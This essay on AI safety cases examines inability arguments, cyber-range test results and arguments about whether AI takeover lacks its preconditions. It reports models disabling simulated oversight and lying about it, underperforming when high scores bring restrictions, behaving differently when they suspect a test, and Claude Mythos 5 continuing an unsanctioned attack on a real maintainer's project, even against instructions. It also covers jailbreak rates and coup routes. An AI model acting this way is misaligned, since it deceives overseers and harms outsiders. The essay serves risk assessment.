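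Cheap, reversible steps are easier to justify than a single large commitment. In the swine flu scare of 1976, for example, making the vaccine was much easier to justify than giving it to people before the virus had spread.

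## Claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

AI companies use the argument from absent preconditions when they release a model on the grounds that it could not help cause a disaster even if someone wanted it to. They name a harm, work out what abilities a model would need to cause it, and test for them. If the model falls short, they treat it as safe in that respect. Researchers call this an inability argument. It has an advantage over most forecasts of wars and financial crises because the company can run experiments on the model itself. But AI improves quickly, and a successor released a few months later may have the abilities the earlier model lacked.

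### How the argument is built

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the standard form. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting, and several British industries already used them. An inability argument is the simplest kind for AI. It has six steps:

1. Testers list the ways in which people, or the AI system itself, could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted the system.
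2. They design safe "proxy tasks", chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out anything on the list.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after extra training on examples of people doing them.
4. That training would have brought out the ability if the system had it.
5. The system will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use.
6. The testers are about as good at thinking of dangerous strategies as the people who might misuse the system, and as the system itself.

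Testers need proxy tasks because nobody can safely check whether a model can help build a biological weapon. They might instead ask it questions about the subject. To assess the risk that a model spreads across the internet by itself, they might test whether it can open an account on a website for paid odd jobs.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through a cyberattack example that begins with an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technically minded person with no security training who wants to find and exploit flaws in the computers that run a country's infrastructure. The claim is that the model cannot raise this person to the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity. To test this, developers give the model puzzles in which it has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. They set the pass mark by measuring how well novices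 and apprentices do on the same puzzles without the model.

Developers cannot test every attack, so Goemans and colleagues tell them to test at least the easiest ones that would do serious harm. If a model cannot carry those out, it is unlikely to manage harder ones. This is an attempt to find a condition that every pathway needs, as the physicists did for a fire in the atmosphere. It is less secure than the physics because "easy" means easy for people, and AI models often fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones people find hard.

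Goemans and colleagues also accept that the list will leave out attacks unlike any seen before. For these, the developer promises to watch for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency, rather than claiming that the model is incapable of them. They point out that the harm could come faster than anyone can respond, and that a company might not switch off its product because it would lose a lot of money. A developer also cannot recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are free to download.

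### Thresholds and the burden of proof

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, shows how companies use the argument in late 2026. It has two main thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. OpenAI says a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-defended real systems, and write working attacks that use them.
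- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from beginning to end.

OpenAI had rated its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, as High. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, it wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. That wording puts the burden of proof on those who claim the model is safe. In October 1973, by contrast, people who expected war had to persuade a sceptical intelligence directorate, and ambiguous evidence left the reassuring forecast in place. If a company adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule a capability out, ambiguous evidence leads to more caution.

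Two decisions about biological risk in 2025 followed this rule. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model could seriously help someone with basic scientific training, but unlike with every earlier model, it could not rule this out. In one of its trials, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. In July, OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

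As far as anyone knows, the earlier inability arguments were correct about the weaker models they concerned, and neither decision shows otherwise. But developers could not rely on them for long. Anthropic had judged its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be below the threshold only three months before its decision.

### How fast the cyber tests fell

The record on hacking is more detailed because the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps testing new models on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack across about 20 computers. TechInformed reports an estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

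| Test | Models that failed | Models that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking scenarios | Every publicly evaluated model at the end of 2025 | Some closed models soon afterwards |
| The Last Ones, with weak defences | Every publicly released model before April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, in April |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Every model before a later version of Mythos Preview | That later version, in 3 of 10 attempts |
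| Zero Energy, a well-defended network | GPT-5.6 Sol, in every attempt | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, in every completed run |

The first row comes from *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills. The third comes from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The table lists only tests that some model eventually passed, so it shows how quickly a claim about all current models can become outdated, but not how often this happens.

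The most striking case is Zero Energy, a cyber range that had no planted way in, unlike The Last Ones (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI spent five months building it with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. AISI's chief executive had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

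Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the test differed from a real attack. The network had automatic defences, but nobody was watching it and fighting back. A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though it gave them no passwords. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users. So the result does not show that the models could get into a real company's network from outside, or stay hidden once they were in.

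AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do. But switching them off is the right way to test an inability argument, which is supposed to hold even if every restriction fails.

The result casts doubt on step 6 of the argument, the claim that the testers are as good as the model at thinking of attacks. Experienced people had designed the network, modelled the threats to it and reviewed its security, yet the models found routes that nobody had planted. The setup mistake probably helped them, but a list of dangerous strategies written by experts in advance may well have missed some of these routes.

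Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra on other targets, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could do meaningful damage to real systems but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI treats its own result as support for OpenAI's Critical rating, which is partly about hardened targets. Both findings can be true, since the targets were different and no standard defines how well defended a "hardened" network must be. A company could therefore honestly say that the capability was missing if it relied on Irregular's finding, but not if it relied on AISI's. The lack of an agreed standard is also why historians still disagree about Egypt's borrowed aircraft.

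### Why an inability can disappear suddenly

Irregular's scores on short, separate tasks were a poor guide to the jump on Zero Energy, AISI's range. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time.

In a long attack, a modest difference in skill can produce a huge difference in results, because one failure can end the attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like The Last Ones, and a model is equally likely to complete each step.

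| Chance of getting past each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 85% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

Real steps vary in difficulty, and a good model can recover from a mistake, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show why a score of zero on the whole attack is poor evidence of a wide safety margin. A model that gets past 85% of the steps looks harmless if testers record only whether it finished, yet the next generation may finish most of the time. Ebola outbreaks had a similar threshold, where a slight rise in infections per patient could turn a small outbreak into an enormous one.

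Measuring how far a model gets is more informative than recording only whether it finishes. British and American testers jointly evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, which is past halfway, although it usually failed to finish. The most capable American models averaged 28.5.

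Irregular found almost no change in evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Because Zero Energy had no active defenders, people may next argue that real networks are safe because models are not good enough at hiding. That may be true of these two models, but a score of about 50% is far from inability, and a criminal who only wants to steal data quickly may not need to stay hidden for long.

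### What a failed test can miss

A model can fail a test it was capable of passing if the testers give it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more computing or different prompting. The model also had no internet access in that test, so it couldn't look anything up. A model that fails now may pass later, because people keep inventing software that helps existing models plan, use tools and check their work. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

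A model's failure on a test is more reassuring if the test was likely to reveal the ability. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and that a test would reveal it 70% of the time. If the model fails the test, the likelihood ratio is 0.3, which is slightly less reassuring than the absence of a warning from the political instability model, and the chance that it has the skill falls to about 11%. If the test would reveal the skill 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 2%. Extra training and good tools are worth the trouble because they make a test more likely to reveal a skill that the model has.

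Attackers can also try more often than testers do. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has an 89% chance of failing all 12 runs of a test. But at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, an attacker could expect a success after spending about $17,000. Failed attempts on a real network may alert its defenders, so repeated attempts are a bigger worry for work attackers can do in private, such as searching published software for flaws.

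Evaluators deal with these gaps by adding a margin of safety. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing easier versions of the dangerous task, so developers can see how far below the danger level a model is. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the pass mark low enough that a moderate improvement after release would not make the model dangerous.

The margin has to last as long as the model is in use. Suppose a model can do hacking tasks that take an expert two hours, while a serious attack would take an expert 20 hours (these figures are invented). If better tools and prompting double the length of task the model can manage every six months, the tenfold margin lasts about 20 months. If they double it every three months, the margin lasts about ten. A company that runs the model on its own servers can test it again before then and withdraw it if necessary. If anyone can download the model,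 the margin has to last for all the years in which people will use and modify it.

### Taking a capability out

Moonshot tried to create an inability on purpose. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, because anyone would be able to download the result. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

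| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, without the material | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the material | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Exploiting a flaw mostly means reading code carefully, working out how it can go wrong and writing a program, and a company that wants its model to be good at programming will train all of those skills. General programming skill turned out to be a good substitute for the material about attacks, which had looked like a precondition for hacking ability.

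People who download the model can also train it further, perhaps on the material that Moonshot left out, a risk that Clymer and colleagues warn about. For an attacker with some expertise, the relevant score may therefore be closer to 90.5%. Removing a skill from one model also doesn't remove it from others. Moonshot reports that the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%.

Open models lag behind the best closed ones, so the claim that no freely available model can do something stays true somewhat longer. The Decoder reports that AISI put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. If the lag stays that short, governments and companies will have only a few months to prepare for an open model with a dangerous ability after a closed model first shows it.

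### Forecasts of what AI will not be able to do

An inability argument about a current model can rest on a test, but lawmakers and people planning defences need to know what models will be able to do in two or three years, and nobody can test those yet. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) predicted AI's progress on four benchmarks, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. When the institute compared the forecasts with events in 2025, it found that the superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the AI specialists 24.6%. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

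These are only four questions, and a single cause, unexpectedly fast progress in language models, could explain all four errors. The forecasters overestimated progress in some methods of fighting climate change, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. But in a second study by the institute, experts in biosecurity and biology also underestimated AI. Most expected it to match a team of leading virologists on a test of solving practical laboratory problems only after 2030, but a model tested for the institute in 2025 already did.

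The second result is more worrying because the experts were wrong about the present. They believed the newest models lacked a capability that nobody had yet measured in them. Thesis9 reports that AISI, which regularly measures hacking ability, also had to raise its forecasts repeatedly during 2026. Someone who predicts that AI will still lack an ability in three years should therefore allow a substantial chance of being wrong, even if every current model fails the test.

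### Where the argument works

For weak models, inability arguments can be very strong. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose output was often incoherent. It is so far from being able to plan a cyberattack that poor prompting or missing tools could not plausibly explain the gap. They rate inability arguments as strong in both practicality and the confidence they can give. Developers can also use these arguments now, whereas some other arguments for safety depend on unfinished research.

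The argument is also unusually easy to check. If a company claims that its model cannot complete a particular attack, an outside tester can try to make it do so, and a single success refutes the claim. Israel could not have run such an experiment to find out whether Sadat still wanted bombers. A closed model does not change its aims in response to what testers are looking for, unless it recognises the test, and the company can repeat the test after every update. If the model falls well short of completing the attack and stays on the company's own servers, that result can be a good reason to expect no harm of that kind during a deployment of a few months.

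Clymer and colleagues rate the argument as weak in one respect, how well it will work for more powerful systems. An AI able to do half of people's mental work would probably have some of the dangerous skills, because hacking and running a business online draw on the same abilities as ordinary jobs. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicted that early safety cases would rely on models lacking dangerous abilities, and later ones on arguments that models would not use those abilities to cause harm.

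OpenAI has already reached that point with hacking. It released GPT-6.2 Astra despite rating it Critical, with tighter safeguards for the public and a more permissive version for approved security specialists. The case for safety now depends on how well those safeguards work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That means almost four fifths fewer tricks succeeded. But if each new trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky.

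## Claims that an AI takeover lacks its preconditions

Tests can show that a particular model lacks a dangerous skill. Some people go further and argue that AI will never take over, or could not do so for decades. In a takeover, AI systems or a few people using them would gain power over society that everyone else could not win back. No such takeover has ever happened, so nobody can find its preconditions by studying past cases. People have instead drawn these preconditions from evolution, the history of technology and past coups.

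According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), humans could lose control of AI only if systems were able to undermine human control, tended to use that ability, and were in a setting that gave them the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about the risk. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

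### No evolved drive for power

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that AI would have no reason to take over. Humans want to survive and dominate because those drives helped their ancestors reproduce, but AI did not evolve, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it. Zador and LeCun also pointed out that orangutans are clever but live mostly alone, and that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* contrasts evolved creatures, which have the same basic drives in every situation, with AI systems, whose goals are narrow and depend on context.

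This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence automatically brings a wish to rule. But Zador and LeCun also conclude that robots "will remain under our command" even in the worst case, which follows only if every route to a takeover depends on an evolved drive.

The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system is more likely to achieve whatever goal it has if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. It might therefore resist control even if it doesn't value power for its own sake. Some laboratory evidence supports this. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms, then gave false accounts of what they had done.

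Training can also produce a goal that nobody intended. In another experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to where it used to be.

One species can also destroy another without any drive to dominate it. Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* cites evidence that habitat destruction is the main cause of extinctions today. People who clear a forest for farmland usually want the land and are indifferent to the animals living there.

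Evolution might later give AI systems the missing drive. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes that pests and germs are hard to eliminate because the ones best at escaping destruction go on to reproduce. If AI systems copied themselves with small changes while people tried to delete them, the hardest to delete would tend to survive. This condition is largely absent at present because developers choose which models to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed.

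### Harmful conduct in a July test

An incident in July 2026 let researchers study why a model had acted harmfully. During a hacking exercise run by UK AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had no part in the exercise. Testers had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that these actions caused no real-world harm.

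Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation with simulated tools. They added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. The more they added, the more often the model, when asked separately, correctly answered that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs.

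The model often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasoning in models' answers about this, and all 15 favoured the conclusion that would let the exercise continue. They suggest that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions helped them finish a task. Their evidence for this is indirect, because they had little information about the training and relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

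The model seems to have been pursuing its assigned task, and these results do not suggest that it wanted power or was trying to survive. This fits Zador and LeCun's claim that AI serves goals set by people, but it counts against their confidence that people will therefore stay in command. The study covered only hacking exercises, so it cannot show how often models behave this way in ordinary use. Attacking one software project is also very far from taking over a country.

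Because the model's answers differ from its actions, asking a model what it would do, or whether an action is wrong, is evidently a poor way to check that it lacks a harmful tendency.

### Slow adoption and human institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between what an AI system can do and how much power people give it. Electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give regulators and companies time to adapt. Businesses also have good reasons not to rely on systems they can't control. In a follow-up later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that "normal" did not mean AI's effects would be small or predictable.

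The evidence on how quickly people are adopting AI is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that Americans have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet, and that the share of American workers using it rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025. But use ranged from 18% in the information industry to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that such comparisons leave out how many hours people use a technology, and that trying a chatbot costs far less than buying a computer did.

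Average adoption is the wrong thing to measure, even if they are right about the economy as a whole. A takeover might need AI only in a few critical places, such as armed forces, cloud computing companies or AI laboratories, and competition gives those organisations a reason to adopt AI early. Subprime loans were a small share of American mortgages in 2007, but the losses fell on banks at the centre of the financial system. The July test shows on a small scale that a model can affect outsiders who never chose to use it.

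Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be stronger if it rested on the permissions people give to AI. Someone could count how many AI systems can move money, change security settings or operate weapons without a person's approval. A consistently low number in critical places would be much better evidence of safety than slow adoption by builders and farmers.

### No technology has done it before

Many past inventions alarmed people, but none has killed a large share of humanity. Of the 17 events in the study that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, eight were famines, five were wars and four were epidemics. Steinhardt counts the absence of technological disasters from this list as a reason to lower the estimated risk from AI.

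It is less clear how much to lower the risk estimate. Suppose that a hundred technologies had been as powerful as AI might become, and none had caused such a catastrophe. The risk could still be up to about 3% for each technology, by the same rule as for the quiet years of H5N1, and that is high for a disaster of this size. The record also depends on how one classifies events. Modern weapons helped make some of the wars so deadly, but Steinhardt counts those deaths under war.

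Steinhardt therefore looks for properties that past causes of catastrophe shared, counting the extinction of other species as well as human deaths. Among causes other than large natural events, two patterns stand out. Epidemics and invasive species involve something new that copies itself and spreads among victims that have not adapted to it. Wars and overhunting involve groups of people who work together to gain land, food or power. AI systems can be copied, can adapt quickly through training, and may become better than people at working in very large groups.

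On this basis Steinhardt estimates that AI adds about 10 percentage points to the risk, over 25 years, of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The historical rate alone gives about 5%.

The shared properties are a better guide than the category "technology", but Steinhardt found them mostly by studying disasters, so it is unclear how often things with these properties do no great harm. Steinhardt acknowledges that most predators and new diseases do not wipe out other species, because the victims adapt or the attacker runs out of victims. Computer worms also copy themselves, and none has caused mass deaths. The properties justify some extra concern, but the figure of 10 points is a personal judgement that the historical data can't confirm or refute.

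### Seizing power takes many people

Nobody has ever taken over a country alone. A plotter needs soldiers to obey, officials to keep the government running and enough of the public to go along. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, they failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. The need for cooperation is one of the better arguments that an AI takeover is unlikely, because it is supported both by history and by the fact that somebody has to guard buildings, make arrests and collect taxes.

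In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could do that work instead. They describe three ways this might make a coup easier:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader.
- People at an AI company could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that an army or government later uses.
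- A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons.

A coup needs enough obedient labour, and until now only people could supply it. AI could replace those people, much as missiles partly replaced the bombers that Egypt lacked in 1973. The argument about evolved drives also doesn't apply to an AI-enabled coup, because the ambition would come from a human.

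For now, people can still obstruct a takeover. Replacing soldiers and officials would require AI and robots able to do most of their work, and a government willing to hand over those jobs. Opponents might also have capable AI. People would probably notice an army being replaced, but a hidden loyalty in an AI system would be much harder to detect. Davidson and co-authors recommend auditing AI systems for such loyalties and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no one company or leader controls them all.

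### Current systems are not capable enough

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that current AI systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but they lost track of their progress on longer ones. They also failed at important steps in copying themselves to new computers, such as passing identity checks. Models had shown some relevant abilities in laboratories, but usually in basic forms. A takeover would require many abilities to work together over a long time in the real world.

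This is the soundest of the reassurances, because no AI system could take over by itself without the ability to do so, but the evidence for it goes out of date. A chart of how well models performed the steps of copying themselves used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which were already old by then. Bengio and colleagues also noted that the length of task agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, going from half an hour to 20 hours would take about three years. Yet two months later Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack of about that length, and by December GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into the better defended Zero Energy on every attempt. The comparison is rough, because Mythos Preview sometimes failed and hacking is only one kind of work.

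In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated that capabilities were insufficient for loss of control, but said that evidence of the relevant abilities was growing. It cited the February report for this, so it adds little independent evidence. Capabilities may well still be insufficient, since it is much easier for an AI system to break into a test network than to hold out against governments trying to shut it down. But anyone who relies on this conclusion now needs tests of the newest models.

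Those tests may also miss abilities that a model has. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

### Applying the six tests

The table applies four of the six tests to the five reassurances.

| Missing condition | Does every route need it? | Has anyone measured its absence? | What could replace it? | Would people notice it arriving? |
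|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evolved drive for power | No | Poorly, since models' answers and actions differ | Goals from training or instructions, or a human's ambition | Perhaps not |
| Wide adoption | No | Partly, through surveys | Early use in a few critical places | Yes, if someone tracks permissions |
| An earlier technological catastrophe | No | Yes | Nothing needs to, because there can always be a first | Only afterwards |
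| Many willing people | So far | Yes, in past coups | AI soldiers and officials | Probably, unless loyalties are hidden |
| Sufficient capability | Yes, for a takeover by AI alone | Yes, but partly on old models | Better tools, more copies or human help | Perhaps not, if models underperform in tests |

Another test is whether the condition is needed for an attempt or only for success. A model that is too weak to take over might still try something harmful, as Mythos 5 did on a small scale. Failed attempts could do serious damage, but they could also provide a warning while the systems are still weak enough to stop.

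The last test concerns the chance that the argument is flawed. Suppose, with invented figures, that these reassurances together imply a 0.1% risk, but there is a 10% chance that they are badly wrong, in which case the risk is 5%. The total risk is then about 0.6%.

Having five reassurances helps less than it seems, because unexpectedly fast AI progress could undermine several of them at once. It could make AI capable enough for a takeover, useful enough for armies to adopt quickly, and able to replace the people a coup needs.

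### One route or many

Whether a missing precondition rules out a takeover also depends on how one structures the argument for worrying about it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about what would happen by 2070 and assigned each a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
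|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically at a very high level | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to make such AI safe than to make it attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of it seeks power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% |
| This ends with humanity permanently losing power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

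Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%. A sceptic needs only one good objection to defeat this argument, because the result is zero if any premise is false and falls to about 0.5% if the third is only 4% likely.

However, refuting the argument would not rule out every takeover. In an AI-enabled coup, for example, the AI might do exactly what its owners want, so people could permanently lose power even if the third and fourth premises were false.

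Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin Scenarios Are Likely (and Disjunctive)* (2022) that a good outcome, rather than disaster, needs several things to go right, while many separate failures could each lead to disaster. He says the world has to be in a state where people can use advanced AI well, researchers have to solve the technical problem of making it safe, and the organisations that build it have to act sensibly. If each were 70% likely given the ones before, the chance of all three would be only about 34%.

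Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance of someone building extremely capable AI, and that if they do, four independent routes each have a 20% chance of ending in a takeover. The overall risk is then about 30%. Proving that AI will never develop a drive for power might rule out one route, which would lower the risk only to about 24%. Proving that nobody can build such capable AI would rule out all four routes and lower the risk to zero.

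The two structures are therefore compatible. Carlsmith's premises are broad, and each could come true in many ways. His third, for instance, does not depend on why AI is hard to make safe. In principle, a correct estimate of each premise would already include every route that passes through it. The practical dispute is about which mistakes people make in estimating. They may forget routes, as mechanics did when researchers left branches off a fault tree. Or they may break an event into so many steps that it looks unlikely, since ten steps that are each 80% likely have a combined probability of only 11%.

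Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how much the choice of premises can change the result. The paper discusses a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which any of four things could save humanity: AI stops improving for technical reasons, people ban the research, the AI's goals are safe, or people detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%.

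But some methods of oversight use AI to watch other AI, and these work only if AI has safe goals. If half of the possible methods are like this, oversight is only 25% likely to work once safe goals have failed, and the risk rises to 9.4%. Others may depend on a successful ban. Conversely, there may be safeguards that nobody has thought of. Grossi works through each change, always splitting the probability evenly:

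| Change to the model | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 6.25% |
| Half of oversight methods need AI with safe goals | 9.4% |
| A third need safe goals and a third need a ban | 10.4% |
| One catch-all safeguard added for anything unknown | 3.1% |
| Four unknown safeguards added | 0.39% |

The highest figure is about 27 times the lowest, although both rest on the same knowledge about AI. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for a single number or even a range. That is fair for this model, which assigns 50% whenever a probability is unknown. With evidence, the way the diagram is drawn would matter less. For instance, if testers knew that a monitoring system missed 30% of dangerous actions, redrawing the diagram would not change that figure.

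### Keeping imagined routes in check

People who worry about an AI takeover often respond to reassuring historical arguments by saying that AI is different. That claim also has a poor record. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, partly for fear of misuse, but released it nine months later and no disaster followed. These examples are also hand-picked failures, and nobody has counted how often such claims come true. More recently, forecasters who expected unusually fast progress have been more accurate than those who did not, but fast progress alone does not make a takeover likely.

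The claim that an AI could take over can also become impossible to refute. If someone shows that an imagined system would lack computing power, money or human help, a defender of the claim can always reply that a more intelligent system would find a way round this. Adding routes to takeover creates a similar problem. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a total risk of about 40%, and someone can always imagine an eleventh. A sceptic can likewise add unknown safeguards until the risk almost disappears.

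One remedy is to say in advance what each route would look like in its early stages. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of a takeover by AI systems that escape their operators. They might say that if this is going to happen, there is a 50% chance that an AI system will keep itself running for a month against its operators' wishes within the next three years, compared with 5% if it is not. Three years without such an event should lower their estimate of a takeover to about 5.5%, while seeing one should raise it to about 53%. A route with no early signs anyone can name deserves a low probability unless other evidence supports it.

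The evidence also has to distinguish between competing explanations. In simulated tests by Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's newer models took fewer unsanctioned actions than Mythos 5, which might mean that they are safer. But they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. We would expect fewer unsanctioned actions whether the models were safer or were behaving well because they suspected a test, so this result barely helps to choose between the two explanations.

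Records from ordinary use would be more informative if companies reported both how many tasks their AI agents completed and how many went wrong. Ten serious incidents in a thousand tasks would be alarming, but ten in a billion might not be. If the rate stayed low as agents became more capable and gained wider permissions, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If the rate rose with capability, that would be hard to reconcile with the idea that companies and regulators had time to fix the problem.
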